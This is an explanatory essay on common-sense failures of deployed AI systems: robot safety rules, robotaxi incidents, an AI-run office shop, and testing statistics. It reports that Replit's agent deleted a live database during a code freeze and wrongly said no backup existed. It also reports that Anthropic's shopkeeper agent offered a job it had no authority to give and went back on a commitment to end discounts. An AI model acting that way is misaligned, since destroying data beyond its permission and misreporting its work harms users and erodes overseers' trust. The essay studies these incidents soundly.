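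A language model estimates usefulness from how well the skill's description fits the user's request. A value function, which is a network trained by reinforcement learning, estimates feasibility, or how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. Suppose someone asks for a drink and no can is in view. Using invented numbers again, "Pick up the can" might get 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for feasibility, a score of 0.03. "Look for a can" might get 0.3 and 0.9, a score of 0.27, so the robot looks for a can first.

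This method stops a robot from attempting what it can't do, but it won't necessarily prevent the car-wash failure, because walking to the car wash is feasible. If the language model rates walking as more useful than driving, multiplying that rating by feasibility won't correct the mistake. Many household dangers pose the same problem, since a robot can put a soft toy on a hot stove.

By 2025, language models that accept images as well as text had begun to control robots. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested whether such models recognize dangers like the toy on the stove. The team, at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV from three kinds of material:

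- Photographs of ordinary homes and offices. An image generator added something hazardous, such as a child standing next to the robot, and a language model wrote good and bad instructions for the scene.
- Reports of injuries from American hospitals. A language model turned these into everyday situations, such as standing on the edge of a chair to reach a shelf.
- Ethical dilemmas, including some from science fiction.

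The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions or actions, but almost all of them are for generating rules or training. The evaluation set has 2,273, of which 1,140 have human labels. The model has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not.

The team also had a language model write rules for robots. The model drafted a rule from each imagined situation and combined the rules into a set, which the researchers call a constitution. It then looked for a case in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover it. For example, a robot that strictly obeyed Isaac Asimov's law against injuring people might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimize harm. This amendment corrects over-caution, which simple warnings in a prompt can also cause.

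Amending one generated set of rules raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. With the best set, agreement reached 84.3%, higher than with rules written by people or with no rules. About one judgement in six was still wrong, but the benchmark concentrates on hazards and difficult cases, so this isn't the error rate to expect in a home. The overall figure also doesn't separate missed dangers from needless refusals.

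Sermanet and colleagues argue that rules written by large language models can help the small, fast models suitable for robots, which may contain less knowledge about safety. People can also read the rules and change them to suit the setting, so that a factory robot freezes when someone comes near while a hospital robot keeps working.

These rules are much broader than at(car, wash) but less exact. One requires the robot to "proactively identify and address potential issues", so the model must recognize the issue itself. A planning rule needs no such judgement but covers only the action it names. Sermanet and colleagues checked each instruction separately, giving the model the rules and the scene each time. That may avoid the competition between instructions that Jo found in a long prompt, though neither study tested this directly.

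The researchers also sketched a "safety brain", an independent part of the robot that would block an unsafe instruction before it reached the motors, but they didn't build the complete system. They say their rules are for research, not for deployments that require safety guarantees.

### When to ask the user

Some errors come from not knowing what the user wants, which rules about cars or stoves can't fix. One of the generated robot rules is to ask for clarification when instructions are unclear. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise have users complete a vague request before planning starts.

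The value of a question depends on how much the answer could change the outcome. In the invented example used earlier for inverse planning, driving was worth 8 whether the person wanted a clean car or a gift card. Walking was worth 9 for the gift card and −1 for the clean car. Let p be the chance that the person wants a clean car, and c the cost of asking. If p is at least 0.1, the best advice without asking is to drive, which is worth 8. An assistant that asks first can give the right advice in either case, so

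- value of asking = 8p + 9(1 − p) − c = 9 − p − c
- gain over not asking = 1 − p − c

If both goals are equally likely, the gain is 0.5 − c. Asking is worthwhile only if it bothers the user less than half as much as a 50-metre walk, which had a penalty of 1. When the user has already said they want to wash the car, p is close to 1 and asking is a waste of time.

Asking a question is much more useful when no single action is safe under every interpretation. Suppose someone tells a household robot to throw away "the old box", and there are two. If throwing out the wrong one is a loss of 100 and each box is equally likely to be the one meant, guessing leads to an average loss of 50, which is worse than the inconvenience of almost any question.

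A system that asks too often becomes a burden. One of the generated rules requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot that followed this literally would interrupt its owner before picking up each sock, and people who are asked constantly may start agreeing without reading the questions. Designers therefore need a rule for when the system should ask, and an obvious one is to ask when the model's confidence is low.

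That rule would not have helped much with the car-wash question, because most of the open-weight models that Li and colleagues measured strongly favoured walking. A system that asked the user only when the odds were close would usually have told them to walk.

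## Limiting deployed systems and finding their rare failures

A system that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, and a checker catches only the errors its rules describe. Developers therefore also limit what a system can do, so that a failure of common sense does less harm. For example, if a car-wash company's chat assistant can only quote prices and take bookings, it can't advise a customer to walk to the car wash. These limits don't prevent every failure, so developers also have to look for failures that nobody foresaw.

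### Operating domains

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions, such as places, weather and tasks, in which a system may run. Robotaxis depend on these limits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes its system as "Level 4" on a standard scale of automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without a person, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and must be able to stop safely by itself if something fails.

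Restricting the domain removes part of the long tail. A taxi that never leaves a desert city doesn't have to handle icy hills. But the system has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. This is easy if a map or a clock defines the boundary, but much harder if the rule is to stay out of floodwater, because the car must first recognize floodwater. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

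Construction zones pose the same problem, because they move. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. That November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

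The ban covers far more road than the construction zones do, which may make rides longer and more expensive. However, a car can obey the ban by checking a map, whereas avoiding only construction zones would require it to recognize them, which is the ability that had failed.

### A safe following distance

Limits can also apply to how a system moves. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of mathematical limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems for cars, and their aim was a car that never causes an accident. RSS turns five "common sense" rules into formulas:

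- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way if others don't give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the formula gives the smallest gap that prevents a collision if the car in front suddenly brakes hard:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a before it reacts, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

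Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

1. Before it reacts, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 21.5² / (2 × 4) ≈ 57.8 m to stop.
3. The front car needs only 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.
4. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m.

Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake by at least b after its reaction time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents a collision, because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and the formula leaves just enough room to brake from that moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane with a program that checks proofs, and extended the guarantee to code that a simulator can run.

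The car doesn't need to understand the situation for this to work. Its route-planning software can make poor decisions, as long as something enforces the gap. But the guarantee depends on the braking values chosen. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a rear car that did no more than the rule required would hit it at about 6 m/s. Setting B higher would prevent this but make the car drive more cautiously. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, and suggest different ones for ice, snow and wet roads, which the car would then have to recognize.

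RSS also can't protect a car from other drivers. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars beside it from steering into it. The formula can't help with an obstacle that the sensors miss either, because it needs the obstacle's distance and speed.

Even with perfect sensors, avoiding collisions is only part of driving sensibly. A car that never moves satisfies the following-distance rule, and a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it while blocking a fire engine.

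### When every car asks for help at once

Self-driving cars generally stop and contact a remote worker when they can't tell what to do. This can go wrong, as it did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service as the city urged residents to stay off the streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the jam an "operational management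 failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and ten workers can each answer one request a minute. The workers receive 400 requests an hour and can answer 600, so the cars hardly wait. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car request help three times an hour. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour. Instead, cars join the queue until only about 200 are still moving, which together send the 600 requests an hour that the workers can answer. The other 600 cars stand still, each waiting about an hour for an answer.

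Remote workers can handle many cars if the cars get into trouble at different times. A power cut, flood or earthquake affects all the cars at once and can cut their connection to the workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile networks. An analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if workers deal with each car separately.

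Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then make fewer requests, which would shorten queues but also remove some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. An operator could instead limit its fleet to the number of cars its staff can help in an emergency, or have cars park automatically once replies become too slow, but either measure would lose it some business.

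### An AI shopkeeper

Software agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as answering questions, need limits for the same reasons. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic.

In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic found that Claudius offered metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost. It tried to sell Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee questioned why it offered an Anthropic staff discount when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced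 that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also said that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

For the second phase Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and changed how Claudius worked:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The stock list always showed what each item had cost |
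| Quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times | Claudius had to research both before answering |
| Customers who might not pay | It could send payment links and collect the money before ordering |
| Losing track of customers and orders | It got the record-keeping software that sales teams use |
| Giving in to requests for discounts | Stricter prompts, and a second agent as its manager |

The shop rarely had a week in which it lost money anymore. Anthropic lists the required research among the most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help human employees avoid common mistakes. This judgement is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because the models, prompts and tools had all changed, and staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

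The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked for permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash refused only about one request in nine. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A developer who adds a second model as a supervisor should check that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

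Some failures remained. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it to work as a security officer, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the pay it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted one staff member's claim about how a whole department had voted, and eventually declared an employee called Mihir the new head of the business. Both agents were also willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 American law forbids. Very few adults would know that, so the onion contract was not a failure of common sense, and an ordinary shop would need legal advice to avoid the same mistake.

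Anthropic gave Claudius no means of making payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. This limit didn't depend on Claudius's judgement. Showing Claudius the cost made sales at a loss less likely, but Anthropic could have prevented them in a similar way, by having the checkout reject any price below cost.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using it to build an app and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to The Stack, he posted on 18 July that the agent had deleted his database anyway.

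heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that a backup existed, although the agent had said otherwise. The app was only a demonstration, but it contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app. The code freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the power to delete live data.

Replit responded by limiting what the agent could change, which protects the data but doesn't make the agent more sensible. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and for the live app, which he said would prevent such a deletion "categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now change the development database but not the live one.

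Separating the databases doesn't fully protect the live one. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live database. If the agent has deleted a column of customers' phone numbers in development, publishing could delete the live column too. Users therefore need backups and should review structural changes before publishing.

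### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to let it through. Nearly every adult would realize that a bus with its stop arm out isn't waiting for them to leave.

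| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all its driverless cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin, Texas, after advice from a remote worker |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
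| November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix worked |

The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this problem before. Engineers call this a regression, which means that a change to one part of a system breaks something that used to work. The usual defence is to turn every incident into a regression test that each later version must pass before release. The test might replay the scene in a simulator and require the car to wait until the stop arm folds. Engineers would then vary the direction of the bus, the number of lanes and the traffic behind the car, because the software could pass a single scene thanks to an incidental detail.

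Such tests accumulate, so old failures should not return unnoticed. But a test may be too narrow if it covers only the cause that engineers found. Waymo's fix stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way, and included other improvements around school buses. On 12 January, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. A test of the driving software alone could not have caught this failure. The test would have to include the remote worker and check whether the car stayed stopped.

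The problem continued, though this took time to establish. Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it. But Education Week (2026) reports that the district had recorded 23 violations by January, some of them after the December recall.

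The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that by November 2026 NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, which does not contradict NHTSA's reason for the inquiry. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the regulator will investigate what caused the later incidents.

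The figures can't show how well the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the regulator has had about a year of reports since. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, most incidents would have followed the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.

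School districts in Austin and Atlanta proposed a simpler remedy, asking Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Limiting the operating domain by time of day in this way would prevent violations during those hours whatever their cause, including a remote worker's mistake, but would leave people without the service at busy times.

### What a clean record proves

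After a fix, a developer wants to know how long the system must run without failing before anyone can trust it. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If the failure rate p were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be about e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. A higher rate would make that chance even smaller, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such trials, the bound is 0.3%.

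Five models answered the car-wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's repeat runs. The approximation is rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, each model could still have a failure rate of up to about 26% on this question.

In 2016 researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the numerator would rise from 3 to about 4.7, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

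Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument. They started from a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which is 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. A car with the same rate would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. In their view, society will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the test distance to tens of billions of miles. They add that any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

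This last objection is too strong if the change is small, since the old miles still provide some evidence. But the August 2025 release shows why it matters. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the release covered about 16 million miles in its roughly eight weeks of wide use. Even if some kind of failure had never occurred in those miles, the 3/n rule would only have shown that it happens less than once in about five million miles.

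The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Miles driven on empty roads are weak evidence of safety in city traffic. The 7,000 dark lights in San Francisco were not independent trials, because the same queue of requests affected the whole fleet. A developer can reduce the amount of testing needed by measuring events that are more common than accidents, such as near misses, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that near misses may not predict the rare and difficult accidents.

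### How many kinds of event are still to come

The 3/n rule puts a limit on one kind of failure at a time. In the long tail, each kind is so rare that this limit offers little comfort, and the developer needs to know how often anything new will turn up. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate this from data that contain no examples of the unseen kinds:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events seen)

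To see why, suppose we shuffle 10,000 events and look at the last one. Its kind is absent from the other events only if it occurs exactly once in the whole set. If 300 kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the last event is one of them is 300/10,000 = 3%. The next real event has nearly the same chance of being new, so about 3% of coming events will be of a new kind.

Even if the developer now writes a perfect rule for every kind of event in the data, about 3% of the events the system meets will still be of kinds the rules don't cover. The 3/n rule suggests that any one unseen kind probably makes up less than 0.03% of events, so it would take about a hundred such kinds, and probably many more, to account for the 3%.

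A new kind of event doesn't always cause a failure. Many people who have never met a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume would still brake for one, and a self-driving car might too. If 3% of events are of a new kind and the system copes with nine out of ten of them, they will cause failures in 0.3% of all events. Writing more rules lowers the 3%, whereas common sense is largely the ability to cope with more of the events that the rules don't cover.

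The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the developer records the costumed pedestrian simply as a pedestrian, the number of kinds seen once falls, and so does the estimate. Davis and Marcus found the same difficulty in deciding how broad a rule about pins and carrots should be. A useful test of whether two events are different kinds is whether the system would need to behave differently in each. The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, so a taxi company that enters a new city has to collect new data.

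### Simulating rare events

Developers don't have to wait for a rare event if they can simulate it. The overall failure rate is a sum over all kinds of event:

failure rate = Σ (how often the event happens) × (chance of failing when it does)

Simulation can measure the second factor quickly. Suppose a car meets furniture falling from a truck once in a million miles. If it passes 10,000 varied simulations of this without a failure, the 3/n rule limits its chance of failing to 0.03%. Multiplying this by one in a million gives less than one such failure in about three billion miles. No fleet could show that on the road in a reasonable time. But if the simulated furniture slides in a way that real furniture doesn't, the true chance of failing could be far higher, and more simulations wouldn't reveal it.

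One kind of driving simulator reconstructs a recorded trip from its sensor data. The simulation is realistic near the original route but becomes less so when the simulated car goes somewhere quite different, because the sensors didn't record what was there. Waymo (2026) presented an alternative, the Waymo World Model. A world model is a network that generates what would happen next. This one generates camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

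Engineers can change how the simulated car drives in these scenes, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or describe in words what they want, such as snow, nightfall or an elephant in the street. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a truck facing the wrong way.

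These examples show how varied the scenes can be, but Waymo's announcement gives no measure of how well a car's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour on the road. This would be hard to measure for encounters with an elephant, since there are few real ones to compare. A network that learns from video can also get the physics wrong, as the tests of intuitive physics showed.

People are harder to simulate than furniture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. Even if a simulator perfectly predicts how one version of the driving software behaves, a new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator doesn't include their reaction, the new version will look safe in simulation but cause accidents on the road. Simulation therefore can't guarantee safety, but it can still reveal many failures that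 engineers would otherwise miss.

Engineers also have to think of the right scene to simulate. Waymo's two best-known problems involved nothing as exotic as a tornado. The school-bus failure happened in a common scene, where the software misjudged what the bus was waiting for. The power-cut jam involved a large fleet, a group of remote workers and a queue of requests. Waymo says that longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, though a more efficient version of its model helps. For the power cut, a rough calculation of how many requests the workers could answer would have been more useful than a realistic view from one car.

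Rare events are easier to simulate for a chat assistant than for an agent that deals with people over weeks, because a developer testing a chat assistant only has to write or generate unusual requests. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for testing language models. Anthropic set up the real shop partly because simulations "only get you so far".

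The shop's customers looked for weaknesses on purpose. When Anthropic's staff lost interest, the company handed Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found their own ways to get things for free. Testers like these can find rare failures much faster than ordinary use. But their results, like critics' lists of failures, can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter a failure, so they can't be used in the 3/n rule or the Good–Turing estimate.

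## What each strategy offers for preventing failures in deployed systems

Operating limits reduce the harm a common-sense failure can do, but they don't improve the system's judgement. Most of the arguments for each way of improving it come from a handful of essays. These essays are mostly about how to build intelligent machines, so a developer who wants a safer product has to work out which of the arguments apply to that product.

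### The case for models of the world

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) make the best-known argument for the cognitive strategy in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They contrast pattern recognition, which learns which features go with which answers, with building a model of causes and effects. A person with such a model can explain an event, imagine alternatives and plan. In their view, people learn so much from so little because they build such models, starting from the intuitive physics and intuitive psychology of infancy.

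Models make it easy to change goals. Lake and colleagues conjecture that a skilled player of a video game could pursue a new goal in it with little or no practice, because the game still works the same way. The car-wash question and its gift-card version likewise involve the same trip with different goals. A system that models the trip should change its advice when the errand changes, while one that has only linked "near" with "walk" will not.

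The AGENT benchmark supports this argument. The planner with built-in physics and goals did much better than the neural network on kinds of scene missing from their training. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model rather than a hand-built model of objects and people, was about as selective as the human raters on CORE-100. In 2016 Lake and colleagues suspected that ordinary training might never produce such abilities from scratch, however much data it used. That now looks too pessimistic for questions asked in text, but it may still be right for video, since the models that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025 did little better than chance on IntPhys 2.

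*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, still describes language models as fragile under small changes that don't trouble people. This is the judgement of researchers who want AI to learn more from the brain, and newer models may be less fragile.

In what they called speculative thoughts on products, Lake and colleagues also suggested that a driverless car should work out whether a pedestrian thinks it is safe to cross or is chasing a lost ball. They expected such reasoning to help most where there is little training data, such as in unusual construction zones and natural disasters. Waymo's cars later had trouble with construction zones and flooded streets, so Lake and colleagues were right about where the difficulties would be. It is unclear whether a car with better causal reasoning would have coped. Waymo's immediate response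 was to keep its cars away from these areas.

### Common sense for when routine fails

Brachman and Levesque observe that most of what people do is routine. When something unusual interrupts a routine, people first use common sense, recalling a similar experience and quickly adapting it. They think harder only if that doesn't work. A machine built this way would need abilities that adding facts to a database doesn't provide: noticing that its routine no longer applies, choosing which knowledge to use, and recognizing when a quick answer isn't good enough.

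TechTalks' *How to solve AI's “common sense” problem*, a review of their book with an interview, describes the machine they would build. The machine would use symbols to store a description of the current situation and a framework of the kinds of things that exist and the properties they can have. Brachman calls this a hypothesis that future work could disprove.

The car-wash failure fits Brachman and Levesque's account in one respect. Chat assistants give the routine answer for a short trip, and Wu and colleagues found that models often have the knowledge they fail to use. But nothing in the question looks unusual, so a system that used common sense only when it detected something unusual would not use it here. Extended reasoning on every question isn't an obvious substitute, since it barely helped on BrainBench. Brachman and Levesque themselves list when and how to use common sense as an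 unsolved problem.

They also believe that nobody should deploy an autonomous system without common sense, and that such systems should be open to advice. Anthropic's shopkeeper, Claudius, showed why openness to advice matters when it agreed to end its discount codes but was offering them again within days. The requirement for common sense is harder to apply. Benchmarks of common sense predict performance on other tasks poorly, so a developer couldn't use any existing score to establish that a system has enough of it.

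How much common sense a system needs also depends on its job. In their book, Brachman and Levesque accept that common sense adds nothing to a machine that only plays chess. An assistant that can only take bookings needs less of it than one that answers any question, so a developer can reduce a product's need for common sense by limiting its tasks.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. When researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, he argues, it helps for a while, but progress then stalls and a general method that can use far more computation eventually overtakes it. A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In a DARPA-sponsored speech-recognition competition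 in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton argues that methods that can use more computation keep improving because computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit. He warns specifically against building in simple ideas about space, objects and multiple agents, which are close to the three systems of core knowledge that DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme chose to study.

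Some of the evidence on common sense supports Sutton. Four decades of hand-written rules in Cyc produced no widely used source of common sense, while networks such as V-JEPA learned from ordinary video that hidden objects persist. But Kamath and colleagues found that more data and larger models were not enough to teach what captions omit, and the planner led on AGENT because it had the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton would leave out. He can reply that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. That reply makes his claim hard to test, because any success for built-in knowledge can be called short-term until another method overtakes it.

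Product developers work in the short term, so a rule that prevents accidents for three years is worth writing even if a better model then makes it unnecessary. Much of the human knowledge in products is also outside the model. A checkout rule that rejects any price below cost doesn't stop the developer from installing a stronger model next year. Sutton's objection applies mainly to knowledge built into the learning system, which can interfere with learning something better.

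His examples also have clear measures of success, such as winning a game, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether advice is sensible. A program can lose millions of practice games without harming anyone, whereas the developer of a deployed system has to limit the worst mistakes as well as improve the average result.

People often cite "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of ever larger language models, but Richard Sutton, who wrote it, is less sure. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called it an open question whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because they use huge amounts of computation but also absorb a lot of human knowledge from text. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. Patel countered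 that a language model could be the starting point for such learning.

Learning from experience has a drawback for safety. To learn by trial and error that soft toys burn, a robot has to put one on a stove, at least in simulation, and what it learns in simulation is only as accurate as the simulator.

### Who should build the model

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind take a middle position in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, their reply to Lake and colleagues. They agree that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they want machines to learn these models with as little hand design as possible. One of the researchers, Peter Battaglia, had led the work on the intuitive physics engine.

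Their main argument is that few domains are as easy to build in as physics and theory of mind, which whole sciences describe. There is no comparable science for modeling human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They add that a hand-built model isn't free of training data, since its designer draws on a lifetime of experience. They would still build in very general assumptions, such as that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and leave the details to learning.

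DeepMind researchers later built PLATO, which follows this approach fairly closely. They supplied the objects, and PLATO learned how those objects behave. AutoToM also supports the argument, since it lost little accuracy when a language model did the design work instead of researchers. If that holds for everyday requests, designing by hand has little benefit.

Lake and colleagues take no firm position on whether the abilities they describe should be innate or learned, so the two sides differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Botvinick and colleagues suspected that the two approaches were slowly converging.

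How a developer can check a model of common sense depends on whether it was written by hand or learned. An engineer can read a hand-written rule that washing a car requires the car to be at the car wash, and can prove what follows from it. A learned model may cover far more situations, but developers can't read what it has learned in the same way, so they have to test it case by case.

### Copying people copies their mistakes

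Human intuition is sometimes a poor standard. Around 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball travels straight once the tube stops pushing it sideways. A robot that copied this intuition would reach for the ball in the wrong place.

Models of human reasoning can reproduce human errors. The noise that helped Battaglia and colleagues' simulator match people's ratings of block towers also made it share people's mistakes. If a developer removes the noise, the right measure of success is how accurately the simulator predicts whether a tower will fall, rather than how well it agrees with people.

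Predicting what people will do is one task that requires modelling their errors. A self-driving car needs to anticipate that a pedestrian will misjudge its speed and step out, and a predictor that assumed perfect judgement would miss this. A company building such cars might therefore want both a model of human mistakes to forecast what pedestrians will do and an accurate physics model to decide how hard to brake.

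### What users expect of a machine

People judge a machine partly as they would judge a person. They expect anyone who can solve university physics problems to be able to work out how to get a car washed, but a chat assistant may only be able to solve the physics problems. If its owner doesn't expect it to fail at the simpler task, nobody will check its answer about the car wash.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a formula for the effect:

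accuracy in use = Σ (share of use that goes to question x) × (1 if the model answers x correctly, otherwise 0)

Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions. Model B can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. People soon learn to ask A only about arithmetic, so it is always right. They see B do advanced calculus, assume it can do basic calculus too, and divide their questions equally among the three subjects. B is right only two-thirds of the time, although it can answer everything A can.

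To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements and trained a network to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

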